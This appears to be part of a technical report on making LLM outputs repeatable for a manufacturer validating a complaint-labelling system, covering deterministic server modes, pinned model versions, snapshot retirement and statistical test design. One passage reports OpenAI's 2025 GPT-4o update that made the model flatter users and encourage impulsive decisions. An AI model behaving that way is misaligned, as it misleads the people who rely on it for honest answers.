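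With LLM-42, a user can ask for repeatable output on one request without slowing the others much. In one test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needed repeatable output, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the speed of the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 cut it to 911. However, the LLM-42 prototype can't share cached prefixes between requests, so the complaint system would have to process its standing instruction again for every complaint.

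### Keeping more digits

LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, reduces the rounding errors instead of fixing their order. It stores most of the model's weights in the 16-bit format BF16, but converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication and does all the arithmetic in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than running everything in FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged across batch sizes and GPU counts, compared with more than 90% in BF16.

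LayerCast makes token changes rare but can't rule them out, because the order of additions still varies. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares LayerCast's outputs on three GPU types and reports that answers still differed in five of 12 combinations of model and task, though never on more than 0.51% of problems. The same data suggest that no finite precision would be enough. The number of near-ties within a given margin is roughly proportional to that margin, so making the errors ten times smaller removes only about nine in ten of the changes.

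### Fixing the shape of the batch

Standard kernels can still be used if the batch size never changes. CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt alone and then fills every generation step with dummy requests up to a fixed maximum, 256 in their tests. This suits busy servers, which need fewer dummy requests. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) built a version of CoRun that took more than three times as long as ordinary batching when it had only four requests to serve.

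Qi and colleagues' own system keeps prompts together and pads each one to a fixed width, so that the other requests can't change the arithmetic. In pairs of runs that differed only in the accompanying requests, ordinary batching gave the same text 53% of the time, and their method did so every time. It added 5% to 7% to the average running time on vLLM, another widely used free server program. The slowdown is greater when prompt lengths vary a lot, since padding is wasted work, and the guarantee holds only for one fixed batch size.

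### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both programs now include batch-invariant kernels, which users must turn on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta in late November 2026. It works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the developers list the models they have tested, from small ones to DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. When a model runs across several GPUs, vLLM also fixes the order in which the chips combine their subtotals.

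SGLang has had a deterministic mode since September 2025. It initially supported only models without expert routing, on one or two GPUs. In LMSYS's tests, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one prompt, while the deterministic mode gave one.

When these modes make the logits repeat exactly, a fixed seed also repeats the whole answer at any temperature, provided the server ties the random numbers to the request and not to its place in the batch, as both programs do.

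*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the best independent check. It compared logits bit by bit in vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on one H200 GPU while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, whether it read a passage as input or generated it, and whether it reused cached results. The table shows how many pairs matched in the deterministic modes when both used the FlashAttention 3 attention kernel.

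| What varied | Pairs compared | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B, SGLang | Gemma 3 4B, vLLM | Gemma 3 4B, SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 296 | 296 | 296 | 193 | 206 |
| Cutting of the prompt | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 70 |
| Reading or generating | 384 | 384 | 384 | 5 | 5 |
| Reuse of cached results | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 10 |

With a different attention kernel, SGLang matched only 3 of the 384 reading-or-generating pairs on Llama. Most of these mismatches would not change a token, and Qin and colleagues don't consider them necessarily bugs. But because of them, a manufacturer can't assume that turning on a deterministic mode makes its own model repeatable. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 and a Gemma 2 model, but not Gemma 3. The manufacturer should start with a listed model, then test it with its own complaints and server settings.

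Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to show that neither scheduling nor caching can change its logits. A second program proved that Vosti's kernels give the same result for any batch. Vosti matched all 5,488 pairs across seven models. The proofs assume that the compiler, which turns the kernels into GPU instructions, works correctly. Even so, Vosti comes closer than the other systems to the kind of proof that the word "might" in draft Annex 22 would require.

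### What repeatability costs

In the Thinking Machines test, a server running Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests in the default mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42. That is 62% longer than the default, or a 38% fall in throughput, from about 38 requests per second to 24. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) mistakenly reports the 61.5% increase in time as a fall in throughput, but a fall that large would have made the run take about 68 seconds. LMSYS correctly reports the same number as extra time.

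Later measurements vary widely. The table converts each into both units.

| Test | Extra time | Fall in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025: modified vLLM | 62% | 38% |
| LMSYS, September 2025: SGLang, average of two attention kernels | 34% | 26% |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026: SGLang, eight workloads | 32% to 56% | 24% to 36% |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026: batch-invariant kernels, worst case | 285% | 74% |
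| Qi and colleagues, November 2026: vLLM, two models and eight datasets | 118% to 150% | 54% to 60% |

The tests used different models, request lengths and hardware, so the table doesn't show that deterministic modes have become slower. But the newest figures for vLLM are clearly worse than the much-quoted 62%. The slowdown also grows when a server is nearly full. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median wait for a full answer from 2.2 to 4.6 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds at 18.

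Doubling the time per request could mean buying twice as many GPUs for a company with millions of users, but it would hardly matter for the complaint system. Qi and colleagues' server took about 0.9 seconds to generate four 64-token answers in the default mode and 2.0 seconds in the batch-invariant mode. At those speeds, 1,000 complaints would take just over eight minutes instead of under four.

A manufacturer with so few requests could avoid batching by processing one complaint at a time, with prefix caching off, but it would still have to check the results. Qi and colleagues repeatedly sent one prompt, alone and with greedy decoding, to Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU and got different outputs. The outputs became identical when they turned off the default attention kernel. Qi and colleagues did not establish why that kernel's results varied, but their finding is an exception to the rule that a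 GPU produces the same result when given exactly the same work.

### Limits of the guarantee

vLLM's *Reproducibility* promises repeatable results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Zhao and colleagues also exclude changes in number format and in how many GPUs share the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bitwise identical results once all of these were fixed, except for some models with weights compressed to integers, which still varied.

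Two lines of work each remove part of this restriction. Zhao and colleagues describe kernels that add numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order, both within each GPU and between GPUs, so a model gives the same result whether it runs on two chips or four. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a system for getting the same results on different types of GPU. ReproFuse avoids the specialised circuits that round differently in each generation of chips, and uses only instructions whose results an international standard specifies to the last digit. Its matrix multiplications were bitwise identical on A100, L40S and H100 chips, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

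ReproFuse does not yet cover attention. As a result, one token out of 381,426 differed between GPU types in one set of mathematics problems, though the final answer was the same. A manufacturer that replaced its A100s with H100s could therefore expect very few labels to change, but could not yet guarantee that none would.

A manufacturer that relies on bitwise repeatability therefore has to put the GPU type, the server software and the GPU layout under change control along with the model. It may want to keep spare GPUs of the same type. It also has to decide what to do when a security update changes the server software, because the new version may not reproduce the old answers.

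The full input, including any text the prompt template adds, must also stay the same. ReproFuse reports that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When the tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts. Fixing the date removed these differences. Without a fixed date, a complaint submitted on Monday and again on Tuesday could get two different labels even if the server's computation is perfectly repeatable.

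### Who can use it

All of these methods require control of the server, so companies can use them if they run open-weight models on their own or rented GPUs. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic don't guarantee identical outputs from the closed models they host.

A hosting company that serves open models could turn on a deterministic mode for a customer, since the software is free. The customer would need a contract that named the model file, number format, GPU type, GPU layout and server version, and promised identical output as long as none of these changed. Without those details, a promise of "deterministic" output might mean only that the host sets the temperature to zero.

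## Provider updates and pinned versions

A manufacturer that rents a closed model is usually advised to pin it, which means requesting one exact version by name. Pinning keeps the model fixed until the provider retires that version, typically after one to two years. The provider still controls the server software and the GPU, and can change either while the model is pinned.

### What can change behind a fixed name

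| What the provider changes | How it could affect a complaint's label |
|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Further training shifts the scores of "serious" and "not" for every complaint |
| Number format | Coarser rounding flips labels that were nearly tied |
| Server software | New kernels or caching change the rounding, and a bug can corrupt the answer |
| Hardware | Different chips round differently, so the label can depend on which chip handles the request |
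| Hidden instructions | A line such as "be brief", added ahead of the manufacturer's own instruction, can cut short the model's reasoning |
| Safety filters | A filter blocks a complaint that describes an overdose, and no label comes back |
| Routing | The provider sends the request to a smaller model or to a wrongly configured server |

New weights or hidden instructions can push many labels in the same direction, which is more dangerous than a few flips among borderline complaints.

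Providers also change default settings. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 29 May 2026 the company began keeping cached prompts for up to 24 hours by default for most customers, instead of holding them only in memory. The tests of prefix caching showed that reusing cached results can change an answer, so a customer who had never touched that setting might have seen different outputs afterwards.

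### Aliases, snapshots and fingerprints

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that customers can request by name. An alias is a general name that the provider can point at a new snapshot at any time. OpenAI introduced the alias "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 and updated the model behind it on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. The longest gap between updates was 43 days, so a manufacturer that used the alias could not have finished a six-month validation before the model changed. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

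A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's "gpt-5.6" is an alias for "gpt-5.6-sol". A manufacturer can look up which model an Anthropic alias currently points to with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*.

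OpenAI introduced the system fingerprint in 2023 to reveal changes made to a model while its name stays the same. The fingerprint is a code covering the weights, infrastructure and other server settings, and OpenAI expected infrastructure updates to change it a few times a year. It also changes when the customer alters a request setting, so customers can compare fingerprints only between requests with the same settings.

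A new fingerprint is a reason to retest, but it doesn't identify what changed. An unchanged fingerprint offers little reassurance, because OpenAI's demonstration produced different texts under a single fingerprint. The fingerprint may also be missing. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists it as optional, and a developer reports getting none in *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

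Other parts of the response are more useful for the manufacturer's records. OpenAI returns the name of the model it used and gives a specific reason when a content filter removed text. If the customer requested a service tier, the response also includes the tier that handled the request, which may be different. This matters because the meaning of a tier can change. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI replaced its "priority" tier with a faster service and automatically moved requests still tagged "priority" to it.

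### Documented changes and their effects

#### GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. On questions asking whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

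When prompted to work out step by step whether a number was prime, the March version of GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, averaging 638 characters. The June version averaged about four characters, little more than "No". The June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so it was right about almost every composite and wrong about almost every prime.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the model's behavior had changed but that it had not lost any ability. They were responding to the first version of the study, in which all 500 test numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composites, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Neither did the divisions needed to check, so the March version scored higher on the all-prime test only because of the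 answer it tended to guess.

Chen and colleagues then added composites, and the March version still scored 84%, above the 50% it would have got by always answering "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who excluded any with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor, and more than half are even. The March version probably identified the easy composites and defaulted to "prime" for the rest.

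The objection is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable, but a change in behaviour would damage the complaint system just as much. If an update made the model answer "not serious" nearly every time, the manufacturer would miss dangerous complaints even if a different prompt could restore the old behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about software built on these models.

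Both versions in the study were snapshots, so a customer who had pinned the March version by name could have kept its behavior until OpenAI shut it down in March 2026. A customer using an alias would have got the new behavior whenever OpenAI moved the alias to the newer version.

#### ChatGPT in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Within six days, people using "GPT-4o" had talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the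 old one again.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. It made no announcement beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

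OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so the product's name gave little indication of which model was answering. An employee who pasted complaints into ChatGPT could not have pinned a model snapshot. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models.

#### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers although their weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation, which blamed three separate faults:

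- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips corrupted some outputs. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A compiler bug, also on TPUs, affected the step that picks out the highest-scoring tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

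Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and TPUs, so two customers using the same model could have had different experiences on the same day. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had fixes in place, and it closed the incident on the 17th.

Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the faults were in the servers. A manufacturer that tested its system on 20 August and again on 20 September would probably have found nothing wrong, yet the system could have given corrupted answers to some complaints in between.

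#### Changes in 2026

The clearest case from 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, then reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April it added a hidden instruction limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop with it in place.

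The models behind the tool kept the same names throughout, and customers who called them directly were unaffected. The faults also affected Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, so a manufacturer that had built its complaint system on it would have been exposed. Anthropic had told users about the lower effort setting, but it took weeks to explain the rest. The early reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. A complaint team with far fewer requests to compare would have had even more trouble detecting the problem.

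OpenAI also changed its servers while keeping the model names the same. On 3 February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its server software and reported that the weights were unchanged. On 13 March it corrected the part of GPT-5.4 that reads images and told customers they did not need to do anything. OpenAI did not report any harm from either change. But if the complaint system read customers' photographs of damaged tablets, the manufacturer would need to record the second change in its change control and decide whether to test again.

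### What a pinned version promises

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a model name. It may still change the servers, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and it warns that these updates sometimes produce minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic says a server update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently, but it does not promise to announce these updates.

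This is more candid than Anthropic's 2025 documentation, which described snapshots with the same date as "identical across all platforms" and unchanging. That may have been true of the weights, but the faults in summer 2025 showed that identical weights can still give different results on different platforms.

OpenAI's 2023 description of the fingerprint also allows for server updates while a model name stays the same. With either provider, a pinned name rules out a new set of weights, the largest kind of change, but the manufacturer still needs regular tests to detect other changes.

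A pinned name covers only the model, so the manufacturer also has to keep everything around it constant. It should call the model directly instead of through a product such as Claude Code, and set options such as reasoning effort instead of relying on defaults. It should also pin the version of the provider's interface. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the interface version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. A customer whose older model still accepts temperature zero would therefore need an earlier interface version to use that setting.

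The manufacturer should also keep its instructions and test cases on its own systems. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the closing date for two services, one that stored customers' prompts and one that ran their evaluations. A manufacturer that kept its approved instruction and acceptance tests there would have to move both, even if its model had not changed.

### How long a snapshot lasts

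Providers retire old snapshots to make room for new ones. The table uses retirement notices from OpenAI and Anthropic to show how long each snapshot would remain available after validation, if validation took six months and began on the date in the snapshot's name.

| Snapshot | Date in its name | Retirement | Lifetime | Notice given | Months of use after validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months | 6 |
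| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 2 months | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | 10 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months | 14 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | 6 months | 23 |

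The last column shows the best case, since few companies would start validating a model on the day it was released. Providers may retire specialised versions much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, on 14 January 2026 and shut it down on 23 July, so a six-month validation begun on the release date would have left nine days of use.

The notice period causes more trouble than the model's lifetime. Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice. It announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A manufacturer that started validating a replacement on the day of the announcement would finish in late May, so its employees would have to label complaints without an approved model for four months. OpenAI's six months' notice for generally available models would be just enough if nothing went wrong.

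The manufacturer therefore has to plan for replacement before any notice arrives. Anthropic commits to keeping its newest models available for about one year from release. If a model lasted exactly 12 months, a team that needs six months per validation would have to start work on the successor the day the first model went into service, and would be validating continuously.

Later validations should be quicker because the manufacturer can reuse its test plan, criteria and definition of "serious". It would still need fresh complaints, and it would have to review its settings because Opus 5.5, Anthropic's recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, no longer accepts a temperature of zero.

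OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but it has set no date.

### Automatic upgrades on cloud platforms

Companies often use these models through a cloud platform, which can have its own retirement dates. Anthropic's dates apply to its own service and to Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud have separate dates. Anthropic tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves instead of waiting for an email.

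Once Anthropic retires a model on its own service, requests for that model fail with an error. This is inconvenient, but safer for a validated system than automatic replacement, because it prevents an untested model from labeling complaints.

Some platforms can replace the model automatically. In 2025, customers who ran OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud could choose between three upgrade settings for each deployment. Azure could switch to a new version as soon as Microsoft made it the default, switch only when the old version expired, or never switch, in which case the deployment stopped working when the old version was retired. Only the last setting suits a validated system, because under the other two the model could change without any action by the manufacturer, while the deployment name in its software stayed the same. Microsoft may have revised these options since, so the manufacturer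 should check the current ones and record its choice in the validation file.

A platform can also spread requests across locations. For some of the newest Claude models on Bedrock, customers must use a name with a prefix such as "us." or "global.", which lets Amazon serve the request from more than one region. The approved configuration should include the full name, because regions could use different hardware.

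### Keeping a copy of an open model

The strongest form of pinning is to download an open-weight model and store it. The manufacturer computes a checksum, a short code derived from every byte of the file. If anyone alters the file, the code almost certainly changes. The server can therefore recompute the checksum each time it loads the model and halt startup if the result doesn't match the approved one.

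To keep a model unchanged, the manufacturer needs to store the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the prompt template, the server software with all its libraries, and the settings. Hatta adds compiler versions, GPU drivers and chip microcode, and proposes a description of the software and hardware that others can verify with a checksum. The proposal is mainly meant to let outsiders rebuild a model from its training data, which is much harder than keeping an existing model unchanged. The manufacturer doesn't need to rebuild the model, although a checksum can't reveal a flaw that was in the weights from the start.

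#### What it costs

The first drawback of open models is that they are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January.

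Three or four months is a small delay for a validated system, because a closed model that takes six months to validate is at least six months old when it goes into use. The gap grows if the manufacturer keeps the same open model for years, but by then the provider would have retired the closed model the manufacturer might have chosen instead. General benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how well a model sorts complaints. The manufacturer would learn more by running both models on the same few hundred labelled complaints.

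Hardware can be a bigger problem than lost quality. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would take up 5.6 terabytes, the memory of about 40 NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Compressing them to four bits would cut that to about ten GPUs, but the manufacturer would have to validate the compressed version because compression changes the answers. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on one GPU.

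Renting is far cheaper for a small workload. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At 500 tokens per complaint and 100 per answer, 1,000 complaints would cost about $2, plus the cost of any reasoning the model writes first. The manufacturer would again have to trust a provider's servers, though it could move to another host with the same weights if Moonshot withdrew the model.

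Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available on its own service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. A manufacturer that began testing on that service should repeat its tests on the downloaded weights, because the service's software and settings may differ from the manufacturer's.

For complaint labelling, a small open model on one or two GPUs is the cheapest way to get a system that changes only when the manufacturer changes it. If no small model meets the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must either pay for a much larger server or revalidate every year or so.

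## Testing the distribution of outputs before approval

A manufacturer can still validate a model that doesn't repeat itself exactly. It runs each test case several times to measure how often the model gives each answer, and sets its acceptance criteria for the combined results. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* that few benchmark studies measure this uncertainty, partly because repeated experiments take time and money. Neither is much of an obstacle when the output is a short label, since labeling 1,000 complaints costs about $2 at the price in the previous section, plus the cost of any reasoning.

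### Deciding what counts as the same answer

The manufacturer first chooses which part of the output to compare. In the complaint system, this is the label, because employees act on it. If employees also rely on the sentence giving the reasons, the manufacturer can extract its facts, such as the symptom, dose and lot number, and compare those. Comparing whole texts makes sense only when another program needs the exact wording.

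The test then needs a rule for when two answers match. For the label, a short program could ignore capitals and punctuation and accept only "serious" or "not serious". The choice of rule can greatly change the results. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) scored the same model answers to school mathematics problems with two different rules for extracting the final answer. Accuracy was 23.2% under one rule and 56.6% under the other.

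Comparing numerical outputs requires a tolerance. The three Copilot answers in *Matter of Weber* differed by about 0.3%, so they count as the same with a 1% tolerance but not if they must match exactly.

Longer texts are harder to compare. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked OpenAI models 41 data science questions 100 times each and measured similarity by word overlap, which is the number of different words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. On one question, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.83 and GPT-4o 0.72. This measure would be dangerous for complaints, because "This complaint is serious" and "This complaint is not serious" share four of five words and score 0.8, while "Serious" and "This complaint is serious" score only 0.25. A second language model can compare meanings instead, but it also makes errors.

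The rule should also cover missing answers. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) got no reply to five of their 16,000 requests, all for the same problem. They dropped that problem for every model, which changed pass rates by at most 0.72 points. The manufacturer should instead count a missing answer as a failure, because a complaint that gets no label still needs attention.

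The test plan should state the cases and their correct labels, the number of repeats, the thresholds and the response to a failed test. The runs should use the settings the system will use in operation. They should also be spread over different days and hours, because server load can change the answers and requests sent in the same minute may all run under similar conditions.

### How many cases and how many repeats

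Suppose the manufacturer tests m complaints, runs each one k times, and scores each run 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of the average score is

variance = B/m + W/(mk)

B is the variance between cases, which is large when the model nearly always gets some complaints right and nearly always gets others wrong. W is the variance within a case, which is large when the model gives different labels to the same complaint. The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured average and the true average. Miller derives the formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) by treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population, which here is every complaint the manufacturer might receive.

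A model with 90% accuracy, B = 0.06 and W = 0.03 could, for example, label 84% of complaints correctly on every run, label 4% incorrectly on every run, and label each of the other 12% correctly half the time.

| Complaints | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.7 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 |
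| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |

Doubling the number of complaints helps more than repeating the original 200 any number of times, because repeats reduce only the W term. With 200 complaints and five runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side of 90%, or 86.4% to 93.6%. If the criterion were 88%, the score would pass but the lower end of the interval would not. The plan should therefore state whether the score or the lower end has to meet the criterion. The lower end is the safer choice.

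Repeating runs mattered even less in two experiments. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3, and about 80% of the problems gave either five passes or five failures. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of which brands models recommend, three models answered 250 questions five times each. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 16% of the variance, and differences between the questions and models accounted for the rest.

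The balance between W and B could differ on other tasks. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the cases, W would be twice B, and four runs per case would halve the variance.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per case to estimate B and W. For each complaint, the manufacturer takes the share of correct runs, p, and calculates p(1 − p) × k/(k − 1), where k is the number of runs per case. The average of these values estimates W, and the variance of the shares minus W/k estimates B. The pilot needs enough cases to give precise estimates. *The Dice Roll Method* applied a similar calculation to only five questions for one model and estimated that 56 repeats were needed, with a lower limit of 19 and no upper limit.

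Adding cases is not always a better use of money than repeating runs, because someone has to establish the correct label for each case. Zhou and colleagues calculate the most economical number of repeats as the square root of (W/B × cost of a case / cost of a run). If an expert's check cost $5 and a run 0.2 cents, the example's numbers would give about 35 repeats. With 200 complaints, however, going from ten runs per complaint to 35 lowers the standard error only from 1.77 points to 1.74.

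#### Counting runs as if they were cases

A common mistake is to treat 200 complaints with five runs each as 1,000 separate results. In the example, that would give a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 1.8. Runs of the same complaint tend to give similar results, so they carry less information than runs of different complaints. Zhou and colleagues found that this mistake made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. With correct intervals, they could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

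The correct interval also depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. If the manufacturer wanted to know only how the model performs on these 200 complaints, B would drop out of the calculation and the standard error would be 0.5 points. Approval concerns future complaints, so the validation report needs the larger standard error.

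Different complaints can also resemble one another, as when twenty customers report the same crack in bottles from one lot. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, treating each passage's questions as a group tripled the standard error. The manufacturer should therefore sample from many lots and products, and treat complaints about one incident as a group.

#### Why temperature zero doesn't reduce the need for cases

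At temperature zero, on a server that repeats its calculations exactly, W is zero and a second run adds no information, but the uncertainty about future complaints remains. In the example, greedy decoding would give one fixed label to each of the 12% of complaints whose labels had been coin tosses. If half of those labels were right, accuracy would still be 90%, B would rise to 0.09, and the standard error with 200 complaints would be 2.1 points. Miller gives a similar example in which temperature zero triples the variance between cases, and advises against lowering the temperature just to make a score more stable.

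When the server reports token probabilities and the label comes first in the output, a better method is to score each complaint by the probability of the correct label. One run then gives the same information as unlimited repeats.

### When no run fails

The formula doesn't work when a model makes no mistakes in the test. If all 200 labels are correct, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never be wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that the usual methods suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but estimate uncertainty poorly on small ones.

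If n independent trials produce no failures, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a shortcut for the calculation behind the 299 heat-sealed pouches. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

The trials must be independent draws from the population that the claim covers. Suppose the model always mislabels the same 5% of serious complaints, perhaps those that mention a symptom only in passing. If the manufacturer picks one serious complaint at random and runs it 300 times, there is a 95% chance that the model labels it correctly every time. With 300 different complaints drawn at random, the chance of seeing no failure is less than one in a million.

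Running 60 complaints five times each also gives 300 runs, but they count as only 60 trials for a fault of this kind, so the upper bound on its rate is 5%. Running one complaint 300 times supports a narrower claim, that the model mislabels that complaint less than about 1% of the time.

### Showing that two models are close enough

When a provider retires a model, or the manufacturer wants to compress one to run on fewer GPUs, the manufacturer has to compare the new version with the approved one. The usual method is to test for a significant difference in their scores. A nonsignificant result means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference, which is likely when there are few test cases, even if the models differ greatly.

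An equivalence test requires positive evidence of similarity. The manufacturer declares a margin, the largest difference it would accept, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests whether it can rule out that the new model is worse by the margin or more, and the other whether it can rule out that the model is better by that much. If both succeed, the manufacturer can conclude that the models differ by less than the margin. In practice, it checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

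The table shows both tests on invented results. In each row, the old model labels 90% of complaints correctly and the new one 88%. The new model gets 6% of all complaints wrong that the old one got right, and 4% right that the old one got wrong. The margin is five percentage points.

| Complaints | 95% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | 90% interval for the difference | Equivalent within five points? |
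|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −6.4 to +2.4 | No | −5.7 to +1.7 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −3.4 to −0.6 | Yes | −3.2 to −0.8 | Yes |

With 200 complaints, the manufacturer can show neither that the models differ nor that they are equivalent. With 2,000, it can show both, because the new model is worse but by less than the equivalence margin.

Singh's formula for the number of test cases is about 6.2 × d / margin², where d is the share of cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. That many cases gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the models are equally accurate. In the table's example, d is 10%, so a five-point margin needs about 250 complaints and a two-point margin about 1,550. If one model is somewhat worse, the test needs more.

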